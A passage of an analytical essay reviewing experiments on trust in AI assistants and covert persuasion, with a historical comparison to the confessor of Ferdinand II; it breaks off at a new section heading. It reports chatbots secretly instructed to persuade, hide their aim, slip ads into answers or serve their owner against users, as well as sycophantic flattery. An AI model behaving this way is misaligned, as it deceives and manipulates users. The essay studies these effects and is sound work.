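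Prior knowledge helped people resist falsehoods more than truths. Across the four experiments, students and other participants who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they will often be closer to 50% confidence than to 90%. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

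Some falsehoods were hard to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days. The AI sometimes had to argue that the starter reaches half its final size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. The AI conceded in 54% of those conversations. A slanted explanation of a tax doesn't contain a contradiction like this for a reader to find.

### Trust that was there from the start

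Jones and colleagues found that people deferred to the adviser from the start and did so less after a mixed record, although the researchers had expected people to distrust it until it had proved itself. The best evidence comes from the fourth experiment, in which 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. That share was 90% after four correct answers, a rise that could be chance, and 55% after a mixed record.

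Those figures understate the effect of a good record, because the AI argued for the truth more often at the start than at the end. A fairer comparison, not planned in advance, shows a rise from 74% to 90%, but another analysis finds that the rise is not statistically significant. Usefulness probably builds some trust in an AI adviser, but exposed errors have a larger and more reliable effect.

This suggests that default trust matters more than the first view implies. The woman with the spreadsheet may have been ready to believe her assistant about taxes the day she first opened it, and the formulas it fixed gave her no reason to stop. If so, a company's assistant can influence people without years of good service, and the AI summary above a voter's search results can influence the voter immediately.

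Some of what looks like default trust may be trust that other assistants earned earlier. Most students today have used a chatbot before, so a first conversation in a laboratory is seldom their first with an AI. In the fourth experiment, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI.

People can also adopt an answer without trusting whoever gave it, since a good argument can persuade a sceptic. The one-line messages, which contained no argument, persuaded fewer than one in five of the confident students who never saw the correct answers, while conversations persuaded more than two in five. Much of the adviser's success therefore probably came from what it wrote, although the comparison is imperfect because the one-line messages openly came from an AI, while the instructions for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor". In the first experiment, students rated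 the adviser that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its advice.

Default trust also varies a lot between people. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. After a short session, 22 of 63 people said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. Trust got the lowest average score of anything the study measured. The study found no difference between researchers and other participants, but it was too small to rule one out.

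### Mistaken or deceptive

Students in the first experiment noticed the errors of an adviser that was always wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was incompetent or deceitful. Afterwards, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that somebody had told it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9.

If an assistant is weak on physics, its user can still trust it about history, but if somebody has told it to mislead her, she should be wary of everything it writes. In Sobel's model, a single exposed lie ends an adviser's influence because the listener then knows he is out to mislead. A real assistant makes many innocent mistakes, so an exposed falsehood is much weaker evidence of an intent to mislead. A user who thinks a one-sided answer comes from a gap in the assistant's knowledge will probably look up the missing fact and trust the assistant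 as much as before.

### Human advisers

The AI did better than the human advisers in the fourth experiment, and it gained more from being right.

| Who took the advice in the last conversation | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

For the human advisers, the difference between the two records was small and could be due to chance. This doesn't show that people give machines more credit than they give each other, because the human advisers were amateurs, and a colleague who knew the subject might have done as well as GPT-5. The advisers had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and about half the time it was not the answer they had chosen themselves. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the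 AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People won't give an adviser much credit for being right if the reasons are absurd. In addition, about half of the participants who talked to a person thought it was an AI.

All four experiments differ from ordinary use in ways that limit what we can conclude from them about politics. Three used students. Each participant had five short conversations in one sitting, earned nothing extra for being right and gave a final answer straight after talking to the adviser. The questions were puzzles, which few people have loyalties about, so a strong partisan would probably be harder to move on a political question. Both models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, are now old. Over months of daily use, people could become attached to an adviser in a way they can't in five conversations, or could notice errors they would miss in an afternoon.

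### Warmth, tailoring and flattery

If people believe an assistant from the start, its manner may be the reason. Schneier expects a conversational style to make people treat a company's product as a friend, but two experiments that varied an assistant's style only partly support this idea.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to decide on a budget for an imaginary flood barrier. Participants first read experts' recommendations to set money aside for risks. They then questioned a GPT-5.4 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. Every version used the same arguments, but some added greetings, praise and emojis, some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, some did both, and one did neither.

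The plain version lowered people's confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the version with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. Warmth and tailoring had no detectable effect on what people decided or how much they said they trusted the assistant. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it, while fewer than 10% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

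The experiment shows that an assistant can change people's decisions without being charming. Yazan and colleagues interpret the result as people deferring to an AI over experts, but the design can't establish that, because no group heard the same objections from a person. The assistant also spoke last, and the decision concerned a fictional city and a subject participants had no opinion about. Participants who gave their own knowledge of AI a higher rating had less trust in the assistant's competence but followed it more, so scepticism about AI in general may again be a weak defence.

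Agreeing with users is a subtler way to please them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinions or kept to a balanced view. Its tone was either warm or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Chatbot came round to the user's view | Chatbot kept to a balanced view |
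|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The differences are small, but they suggest that people notice flattery more when it comes with enthusiasm. A 24-year-old man who got the warm, agreeable version called it a "yes man" that he would not take seriously. Another man, aged 26, noticed that his chatbot agreed with him, but he thought this was because he had been making good points, not because its makers had programmed it to agree.

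Neither agreement nor warmth changed people's opinions of self-driving cars in this experiment, though agreement might be expected to leave opinions where they are. The Princeton audits measured a slant towards the user's own party, with no change of tone. These results suggest that people find this kind of agreement the most genuine.

Flattery may matter more when an assistant is trying to change someone's mind. When Jones and colleagues sorted their conversations by tactic, an AI that flattered a person in its first message was more likely to persuade them, while one that appealed to authority was less likely to. The flattery was not randomly assigned, though, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree.

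### How soon different tasks reveal a mistake

People corrected their reliance only when they saw the right answers, so it matters how often they see them in everyday life. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback can arrive late, as with dietary or career advice. It can also never arrive, or be hard to interpret, because a job application may fail for many reasons.

| Task | When the user learns whether the advice was good | What can confuse the lesson |
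|---|---|---|
| Code or a spreadsheet formula | Within seconds, if it fails | It may run and still give a wrong total |
| A recipe | At dinner | The oven or the cook may be at fault |
| A medical choice | After days, months or years | Many complaints clear up whatever the patient does |
| A political judgement | Usually never | Nobody sees what the other policy would have done, and people disagree about what a good result is |

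In the medical case, the outcome can be weak evidence about the adviser even when the patient sees it. Suppose 85% of patients recover after good advice and 80% after bad advice. If a patient thinks the assistant is equally likely to be a good or a bad adviser, and she then recovers, she should raise her estimate that it is a good one from 50% to just under 52%, though she may well feel that the assistant cured her.

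Users therefore learn a lot about whether an assistant's formulas work but almost nothing about whether its political answers are reliable. If they judged each subject separately, their trust in its political answers would stay where it started, but if they judge the assistant as a whole, its success with formulas will increase their trust in everything else it says, including about politics.

### From spreadsheets to taxes

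People's beliefs about an assistant's accuracy partly carry over from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI had a different, fixed accuracy at each task. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next.

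They also revised those beliefs only about half as fast as the evidence warranted, so a mistaken starting belief lasts longer than it should. On a political question, they would have no evidence to revise it with. People more inclined to trust automation also started with higher expectations, so some of the link between tasks may come from people who expect AI to do well at everything.

People still trust an assistant more with some tasks than with others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, for five jobs. Their average trust was between 3.85 and 3.95 for advice and other low-stakes tasks, but 3.10 for drafting an email, which they strongly wanted to approve first. With so few students this is only a hint, but they were more cautious where a mistake might embarrass them in front of someone else. Asking for an explanation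 of a tax seems closer to the low-stakes tasks.

Both studies concern whether an AI will do a job well. Neither tested whether success at one job makes people less wary of slant in another, and Jones and colleagues always used the same kind of puzzle for the adviser's record and for the final test. An experiment that filled this gap might run as follows:

1. Researchers record people's opinions on several little-known tax proposals, then give them practice spreadsheets to work on for a month.
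2. One group gets an assistant whose formulas work. Another gets an assistant whose formulas often fail in ways the spreadsheet exposes.
3. Everyone then asks for an explanation of one of the taxes. Some get an even-handed one. Others get one in which every statement is true but which dwells on the revenue and barely mentions who pays.
4. Half of the people with the reliable assistant get their explanation from a new assistant under a different name.
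5. The researchers measure opinions again, record who looked for a second source, and ask what the explanation left out.

If the slanted explanation shifted people's opinions more when it came from the assistant with the good record than from the one with the bad record, the trust people gained from its help with spreadsheets would have carried over to taxes. If the new assistant shifted opinions as much as the proven one, the good record would have added little, and default trust would explain most of the effect. Answers to the question about omissions would show whether trust had made the slant harder to notice, or whether nobody notices it regardless of the assistant's record.

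Such a study is feasible. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Chen, Kalla and Le tested far more people in their research on political persuasion, though each person had one conversation instead of taking part for a month.

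## Whether people are moved more when they do not know an assistant's purpose

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, 1994) describes how people learn to deal with attempts to persuade them, using what they know about the product, the seller and how selling works. For example, a man trying on a jacket is pleased when the salesman says it suits him, until he remembers that the salesman works on commission. Once he recognises the compliment as a sales tactic, it means something different to him, and he will probably give it less weight.

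Researchers have mostly taken Friestad and Wright's model to predict that recognising an attempt at persuasion makes people resist it, though the model allows for other responses. A customer who wants the jacket anyway may enjoy the salesman's compliment, or use his eagerness to get a discount. If the prediction holds for AI, a slanted answer should move people less when they know that somebody intended it to persuade them.

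Recognising a tactic also takes attention. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that people with other things on their minds were less suspicious of a flattering salesperson than people who were free to think about her, unless her motive was obvious. The woman with the spreadsheet is also preoccupied, and an explanation of a tax doesn't make any motive behind it obvious.

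### Showing people a chatbot's instructions

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the prediction on 1,500 British adults. A few days later, an EU rule took effect that requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and the researchers wanted to know whether such a notice would protect anyone. Their experiment went as follows:

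1. A participant rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card and a banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions on it.
3. Everyone had a short conversation with the same chatbot, which argued for the policy. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was doing so.
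4. The participant rated the policy again.

The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, by 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label, and by 6.3 points among those who had read its instructions.

People noticed the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% later reported remembering one.

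The instructions told people something new. Those who read them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt less warmly towards the chatbot, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the first group, so the chatbot's loss of influence was not due to people giving up on the conversation. The instructions' estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. It didn't clearly depend on whether people already supported the policy, unlike the effect of Nazi radio, which depended heavily on what listeners already believed.

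Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all three groups that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the experiment did not compare informed users with unsuspecting ones. Even people who saw no notice had some reason to expect persuasion. Someone who asks her usual assistant about a tax gets no such hint, so learning that it was told to promote the tax might change her response more than the notice changed theirs. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the notice's parts, and people may have reacted more to the chatbot's instructions to hide its aim than to the aim itself.

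People who could see the instructions still moved 6 points in the chatbot's direction. Some may have decided that its arguments were good, and it is reasonable to be persuaded by a good argument even from an interested party. As with German radio listeners, knowing the sender's purpose reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

### Warnings about AI in general

A general warning about AI models is easier to deliver than a chatbot's instructions, which few companies would print above each conversation and most users wouldn't read. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments, one on housing and one on 15 political questions. The warning said that AI models can sound confident without being balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they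 may stress one side of an issue. A chatbot then argued against most participants' opinions.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side their chatbot would take. This detail made no detectable difference, so most of the effect seems to have come from the general reminder.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested an accusation of political bias instead of a neutral warning. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change all the participants' minds.

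| What people learned before the conversation | How much less the chatbot moved them | Study |
|---|---|---|
| That it was an AI | No less | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Its purpose and instructions | About half | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| That AI can have instructions to persuade and may stress one side | 46% | Orchinik and Rand |
| That its training data leaned towards the other party | 23% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
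| The same, with the photograph | 28% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |

These results support the prediction fairly well. Some of the reduction may come from people not wanting to look gullible to researchers who have just warned them. That is less likely to explain the housing experiment, which measured where people chose to donate money as well as their stated opinions.

The accusation made people more resistant to an argument they might have been better off accepting. In that experiment, ChatGPT argued for the view that most economists hold, and 34% of participants who read no message about bias gave up their original opinion, compared with 22% of those who saw the photograph. A politician who wants supporters to ignore accurate answers can therefore partly succeed by calling the chatbot biased, whether or not it is. Resistance is only useful if people direct it at slanted answers, and none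 of these experiments tested whether a warning helped people tell those from fair ones.

DiGiuseppe and Robison told another group that chatbots can be biased, without saying in which direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. People who read this milder message, which companies have an obvious reason to prefer, were significantly easier to persuade than those who read that the chatbot leaned towards the other party.

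In the study by Orchinik and Rand, the warning did not noticeably lower people's trust in AI in general. This is good if the aim is to make people careful about politics without putting them off a useful tool. But it may also mean that the warning's effect is short-lived, because people who trust AI as much as before may be just as unguarded in next week's conversation unless they are warned again. Repeating the warning in every conversation could solve this, but people may stop reading it.

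### Arguing with a machine

In both experiments that measured it, people who were informed of the assistant's purpose argued back more. This may matter a good deal, because people seem to argue less with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In earlier tests, many people had said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to persuade it.

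People may also be less suspicious of a machine. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resisted opposing views less. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes similar experiments in which people were more willing to listen to the other side and share its arguments when they thought an AI had written the message. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, sees this as a possible way to reduce hostility between parties, though the same openness would also help anyone using an AI to spread propaganda.

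The evidence is mixed. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a policy message as written by an AI or by a human expert did not change its effect. That fits Tomaino's explanation, since nobody can argue with a printed message. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment with live conversations in which people were also persuaded about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a person. Perhaps the difference appears on low-stakes questions, like when to exercise, and disappears when people care about the answer.

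### Writing with a biased assistant

Warning people about an AI's bias did not reduce its influence in one large study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Researchers from Cornell and three other universities asked about 2,500 people to write about public issues with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's side on all four issues.

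The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

The late warning's failure is easier to explain, because people had already formed an opinion by then. People in the sleeper-effect experiments who learned about a source after reading also had to undo what they had absorbed. The early warning's failure is more surprising, because similar warnings cut the effect of a conversation by about half.

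One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that people can argue with a chatbot more easily than with a suggestion in their own sentence. A warned person knows to be suspicious of a chatbot's claims because they come from another source. A suggested phrase appears while the writer is deciding what to say, so she has to consider it as a possible thought of her own before accepting it. If she accepts it, she has argued for the position herself. Irving Janis and Bert King found in 1954 that students who had to give a talk in favour of a view moved towards it more than students who only listened.

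People's opinions changed less when they read the same kind of suggestions as ordinary text than when they wrote alongside them, so the writing seems to matter. But Sterling Williams-Ceci, another of the researchers, told PsyPost that opinions shifted even when the analysis included people who didn't accept the suggestions, and that seeing them may be enough (*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). If so, putting one's name to an argument cannot be the whole explanation, though rejecting a suggestion still means thinking about it.

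The second of the study's two experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the warnings, since it divided 1,097 people among several groups. The warnings probably did not halve the effect, but they may have reduced it a little.

People who use an assistant to explain things may therefore benefit from a warning that does little for people who use one to write. Many people do both. The woman might ask about the tax and read the answer with some care, then accept three suggested sentences in an email about it to her councillor.

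### Adverts inside the answer

A company has a more obvious motive to influence shopping than politics, and several researchers have hidden advertising in a chatbot's answers to test whether people notice. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot that sometimes included personalised product recommendations in its replies. People struggled to spot the unlabelled adverts, and many preferred the answers containing them. When they learned about the hidden adverts, they found the practice manipulative.

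Labels did not reliably alert people to the adverts. The researchers modelled them on the labels Google uses for sponsored search results. Of the 60 people who got labelled adverts, 29 neither noticed the label nor clicked on it, and only 4 clicked for more information. In the British experiment almost everyone noticed the label, but it appeared on a card before the conversation and stayed on the screen throughout.

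Some people noticed the adverts because the chatbot inserted them clumsily. One user kept trying to stop it from adding product links to a job cover letter. Another asked, "what? are you advertising products to me?" Most of those who objected told the chatbot to leave the adverts out. That is a sensible response to a product link, which a user can see, but she can't ask the chatbot to restore a fact about a tax if she doesn't know it is missing.

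AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) points out that even a routine request can reveal a lot about a person, which gives companies a reason to build detailed profiles for advertising. In a small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted its arguments to signals from the bodies of 24 participants. They rated it as more persuasive when it did this, but the advantage shrank after the researchers told them about the sensors. Because the researchers always told them halfway through the session, participants may instead have grown used to the chatbot or tired of it.

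*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that measured choices instead of impressions. In January 2024, participants discussed books with GPT-4, which had secret instructions to favour one of two titles. About 36% changed their choice of book. When asked whether the chatbot had been trying to influence them, 39% did not guess that it had. Far fewer people would probably have noticed if nobody had asked, because the question was itself a hint and a correct answer could earn a £2 bonus.

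### Hidden aims in everyday advice

People also ask chatbots about their jobs, health and relationships, where it is harder to say what someone would gain by influencing them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,035 Americans asked a chatbot for such everyday advice. For some, the chatbot secretly served its owner by trying to keep users coming back, encourage work at the expense of rest, get them to share personal data, sell them something or influence their beliefs. For others, it secretly promoted the user's own well-being.

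Chatbots with harmful aims changed people's beliefs more than those with benign aims did. Most people already believe that they should rest and guard their personal data, so a chatbot arguing for these things has less room to change their minds. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that bad advice is more persuasive.

The hidden aims influenced these participants even though about 72% of them used AI often or daily and, as a group, they were more sceptical about relying on it for advice than about its information.

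### Slant without a persuader

Telling people a chatbot's purpose can protect them only if the chatbot has a purpose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues asked people to read about a general strike in 1919 and a student protest in 1968, both in the United States. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. People who read GPT-4o's default summary, written with no instruction to take a side, then expressed more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia.

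The experiment shows that choosing an ordinary AI summary over an encyclopaedia article can affect a reader's opinions. It cannot establish which account was fairer, because Wikipedia's editors have their own opinions.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) similarly found that an AI that only supplied relevant facts, with no instruction to persuade, weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as an AI that was trying to change their minds. This influence was probably good for people. But if the facts cause most of the change, the choice of facts matters a great deal, and an honest notice that the AI has no instructions to persuade would not protect people from a one-sided selection.

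The small slant towards a user's own party that the Princeton audit found seems to be of this kind too. A general warning that AI may stress one side would still apply to it, but a rule requiring companies to publish their chatbots' instructions would not uncover it.

### Eight weeks of secret persuasion

In most of these experiments, people had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot on a subject the researchers chose. The worry about trusted assistants concerns something slower, in which a person uses an assistant for weeks and now and then gets a slanted answer. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes much closer to testing this. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

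1. The first group got a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
2. The second group got an ordinary chatbot.
3. The third group also got an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

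This is the best evidence so far against the view that trust earned by usefulness leaves people highly vulnerable to influence. Participants were using the chatbot for other things and did not know it was meant to persuade them, yet two months of this had only about a tenth of the effect of one open attempt. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument.

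The result does not show that people resist secret persuasion better than open persuasion, because the two groups also differed in how much persuasion they got. The open conversations were entirely about the policy, whereas the secret persuader had to wait for the subject to come up, and most people seldom talk to chatbots about economic policy. If 0.034 is the average for the whole group, including people who never raised the subject, the effect on those who did could have been much larger.

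| Share of the group with whom the policy came up | Average effect on those people, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.034 |
| Half | 0.07 |
| One in ten | 0.34 |

In the first row, secret persuasion would be weak even for people who heard it, while in the last it would move them about as much as the open conversation. The average alone can't show which row is right, and the difference matters for the woman with the spreadsheet because she did ask about the tax. In every row, though, a company trying to change the public's mind about a policy would have limited influence because people rarely bring it up.

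An average this small is also hard to measure precisely. If the three groups were equal in size and opinions were fairly stable (a correlation of 0.8 between people's earlier and later answers), the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations either way. The true effect could be zero, or as much as 0.08. Even 0.08 is less than a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

The timing may have favoured the open conversation. If the researchers asked for opinions soon afterwards, they measured its effect at its peak. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of a conversation's effect had faded when people answered again months later, and the same might have happened here. The secret arguments came up at various points over eight weeks, so some of their effect may have faded before anyone measured it.

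An eight-week experiment also can't show what happens over years of use. Suppose an assistant moves opinions by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks. If none of this faded, the shift after a year would be about 0.22. If half of the accumulated effect faded every eight weeks, the shift would never exceed 0.07. The effects of single conversations fade quickly, so a figure closer to 0.07 seems more likely. But the effects of repeated arguments may last longer, and no such experiment has continued for years.

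The secret chatbot also always argued against what the person already thought, which made persuasion harder. An agreeable assistant would meet less resistance, but if it only made people surer of their opinions, a yes-or-no question about the policy would not detect this effect.

A week before this study came out, the LessWrong essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that AI persuades people impressively in studies but that there is no evidence that it does so outside them. Any campaign or intelligence agency could have been using the technology by then, so the absence of visible results counts against the more alarming predictions. But that absence is weaker evidence about secret persuasion than about open persuasion, because people whose minds a chatbot had changed slightly would have no reason to report it. The field experiment is more convincing because it compared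 people who got the secret arguments with people who did not.

### Noticing influence and being moved by it

Influence that people don't notice isn't necessarily especially powerful. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 keen readers chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored.

| How readers looked for a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
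|---|---|
| Search engine, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a briefing for the reader | 56% |
| The same, but the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing | 41% |

The drop from 61% to 56% could be chance, so the labels and the briefing may have made no difference. Disclosure mattered less here than in politics, perhaps because a reader choosing a free novel has little to lose by taking a salesman's advice.

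Readers were less likely to notice the promotion when the chatbot hid its aim, and fewer than one in ten did. Hiding the aim also made the chatbot less effective, presumably because it had to avoid pushing hard. Even so, it sold sponsored books to nearly twice as many readers as the search engine did. Like the field experiment, this suggests that a persuader often has to choose between having a large effect and going unnoticed.

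People can also notice a slant and still be swayed by it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes a study in which Democrats and Republicans gave their views on political topics and divided up a city's budget with help from a chatbot. About half of those given a biased chatbot correctly said afterwards that it was biased, but it had influenced them as much as those who hadn't noticed. The biased chatbots framed the choices differently from the neutral one, but didn't use more tricks such as appeals to authority.

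This seems to contradict the experiments in which informed people moved only half as far. The most likely reason is that people who read a warning beforehand could argue with the chatbot from its first message, while those who spotted the bias themselves may have done so late in the conversation, or only when the researchers asked. The people who spotted it were also not a random half of the participants. The most strongly biased answers may have been the easiest to spot, and they would also have had the most influence.

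Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether people changed their minds and whether they recognised the assistant's purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) sets out a way to do this. After a conversation of 7 to 10 turns, participants say again what they believe, how good the advice was and what they think the chatbot was trying to achieve. They then learn its hidden aim and judge the same advice a second time. A participant who changed her mind but named the wrong aim was influenced without understanding why. If she changed her mind despite naming the right aim, a label would probably not have helped her much.

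Smaller effects also take larger studies to detect. Suppose half the public supports a tax, and researchers compare people who use a slanted assistant with people who use a fair one, without knowing what either group thought before. They would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 21 percentage points, and about 39,000 in each to detect a shift of 1 point. If about 60 million Americans use a chatbot every day, a 1-point shift among all of them would still mean 600,000 people changing sides on the tax.

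## What clergy and royal confessors show about trusted advice

Kalla's experiment on secret persuasion lasted eight weeks, but a parish priest might advise the same family for thirty years. He baptised the children, taught them, sat with the dying and sometimes told parishioners how to vote. The evidence on such advice is messier than experimental evidence, but it gives some idea of how strong a trusted adviser's influence can become, who notices it and what limits it.

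### An emperor and his confessor

A confessor is a priest who regularly hears a Catholic's sins in private and gives advice about right and wrong. In the seventeenth century, many Catholic rulers chose confessors from the Jesuits, a religious order. A ruler's conscience affected decisions about taxes, treaties and wars, so the priest who guided it could have great political influence.

The Jesuit William Lamormaini ran the university in Graz when the future emperor Ferdinand II governed the surrounding lands from that city. *The Jesuits and Politics in Time of War* (Bireley, 2002) describes how the two men became friends there, years before Lamormaini became Ferdinand's confessor in 1624.

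By early 1628, Catholic armies controlled much of northern Germany. Lamormaini saw their victories as a summons from God to take back the church lands that Protestants had seized since a peace treaty of 1555. In March 1629, Ferdinand bypassed the assembly that normally made the empire's laws and issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered the return of these lands. *The Catholic Triumph*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the total at more than a dozen prince-bishoprics (territories ruled by bishops) and some 500 monasteries and other foundations.

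Lamormaini's order stood to gain, because he planned to pay for new Jesuit colleges across northern Germany with income from the recovered lands. This probably didn't trouble Ferdinand, who admired the Jesuits and wanted them to flourish.

The decisive argument came in 1630, when Ferdinand met the empire's leading princes at Regensburg. His first minister, Johann Ulrich von Eggenberg, wanted to offer the Protestants some concessions. Lamormaini and his allies said it would be a sin to waste an opportunity God had provided. The moderates objected that this amounted to claiming a divine revelation. Ferdinand and the other Catholic princes refused to compromise.

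The Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, had already landed in Germany with an army. In 1631 the two major Protestant states that had stayed loyal to the emperor joined Gustavus, largely because of the dispute over the Edict. He then crushed the Catholic forces at Breitenfeld, and the following year he occupied Munich.

Lamormaini was an expert on religion, not strategy. According to an official at the papal embassy in Vienna, he influenced the emperor by making everything a matter of conscience. This let him extend the emperor's trust in him on religion to other subjects. An AI assistant that is good with formulas doesn't need to do this, because the user asks it about the tax herself.

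### How much Lamormaini changed

Ferdinand II was a militant Catholic long before Lamormaini became his confessor. Bireley's *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War* (2003) describes Ferdinand's vigorous campaign to restore Catholicism in the lands he ruled from Graz. A review of the book in Reviews in History adds that Lamormaini could play such a large part in policy only because Ferdinand wanted him to. His successor, Ferdinand III, also had a Jesuit confessor but kept him out of political discussions.

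Ferdinand might therefore have issued something like the Edict without Lamormaini. The confessor's influence is easier to see at Regensburg, where the emperor's chief minister urged the opposite course. Maximilian of Bavaria, another leading Catholic prince, later blamed the militant Jesuits for the failure to compromise there.

Many people noticed Lamormaini's influence. His enemies said the Jesuits ruled the empire, according to the Catholic encyclopaedia on New Advent. Spain's chief minister, the count-duke of Olivares, was angry that Lamormaini was obstructing Spanish plans in Italy. In 1631 he summoned seven prominent Jesuits to Madrid and threatened to put their order in Spain under closer royal control. A Hungarian cardinal reported that nearly his whole kingdom wanted Lamormaini dismissed.

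None of this changed Ferdinand's mind. He knew who was advising him and what Lamormaini wanted, but he may not have known what other people were trying to tell him. In 1632 the head of the Jesuits, Muzio Vitelleschi, wrote to Lamormaini about complaints from Germany. One was that when the emperor asked Lamormaini to consult other Jesuits, Lamormaini tried to persuade them of his own view and, if he failed, tried to keep their opinions from the emperor. If that was true, Ferdinand may have thought several advisers agreed when he was hearing from only one.

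Defeat weakened Lamormaini's case but did not settle the argument. Adam Contzen, Maximilian's confessor and another militant, blamed the disaster on the sins of the German clergy. A believer could accept that explanation and still think the policy had been right.

In February 1635, Ferdinand asked a conference of theologians whether he could in good conscience sign a peace that made concessions on the Edict. Lamormaini spoke more than any of the other 23 participants, but the great majority, including two Jesuits, disagreed with him. Ferdinand accepted the peace. He still wanted religious advice, but this time Lamormaini couldn't keep other theologians' opinions from him.

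### What could replace rival courtiers
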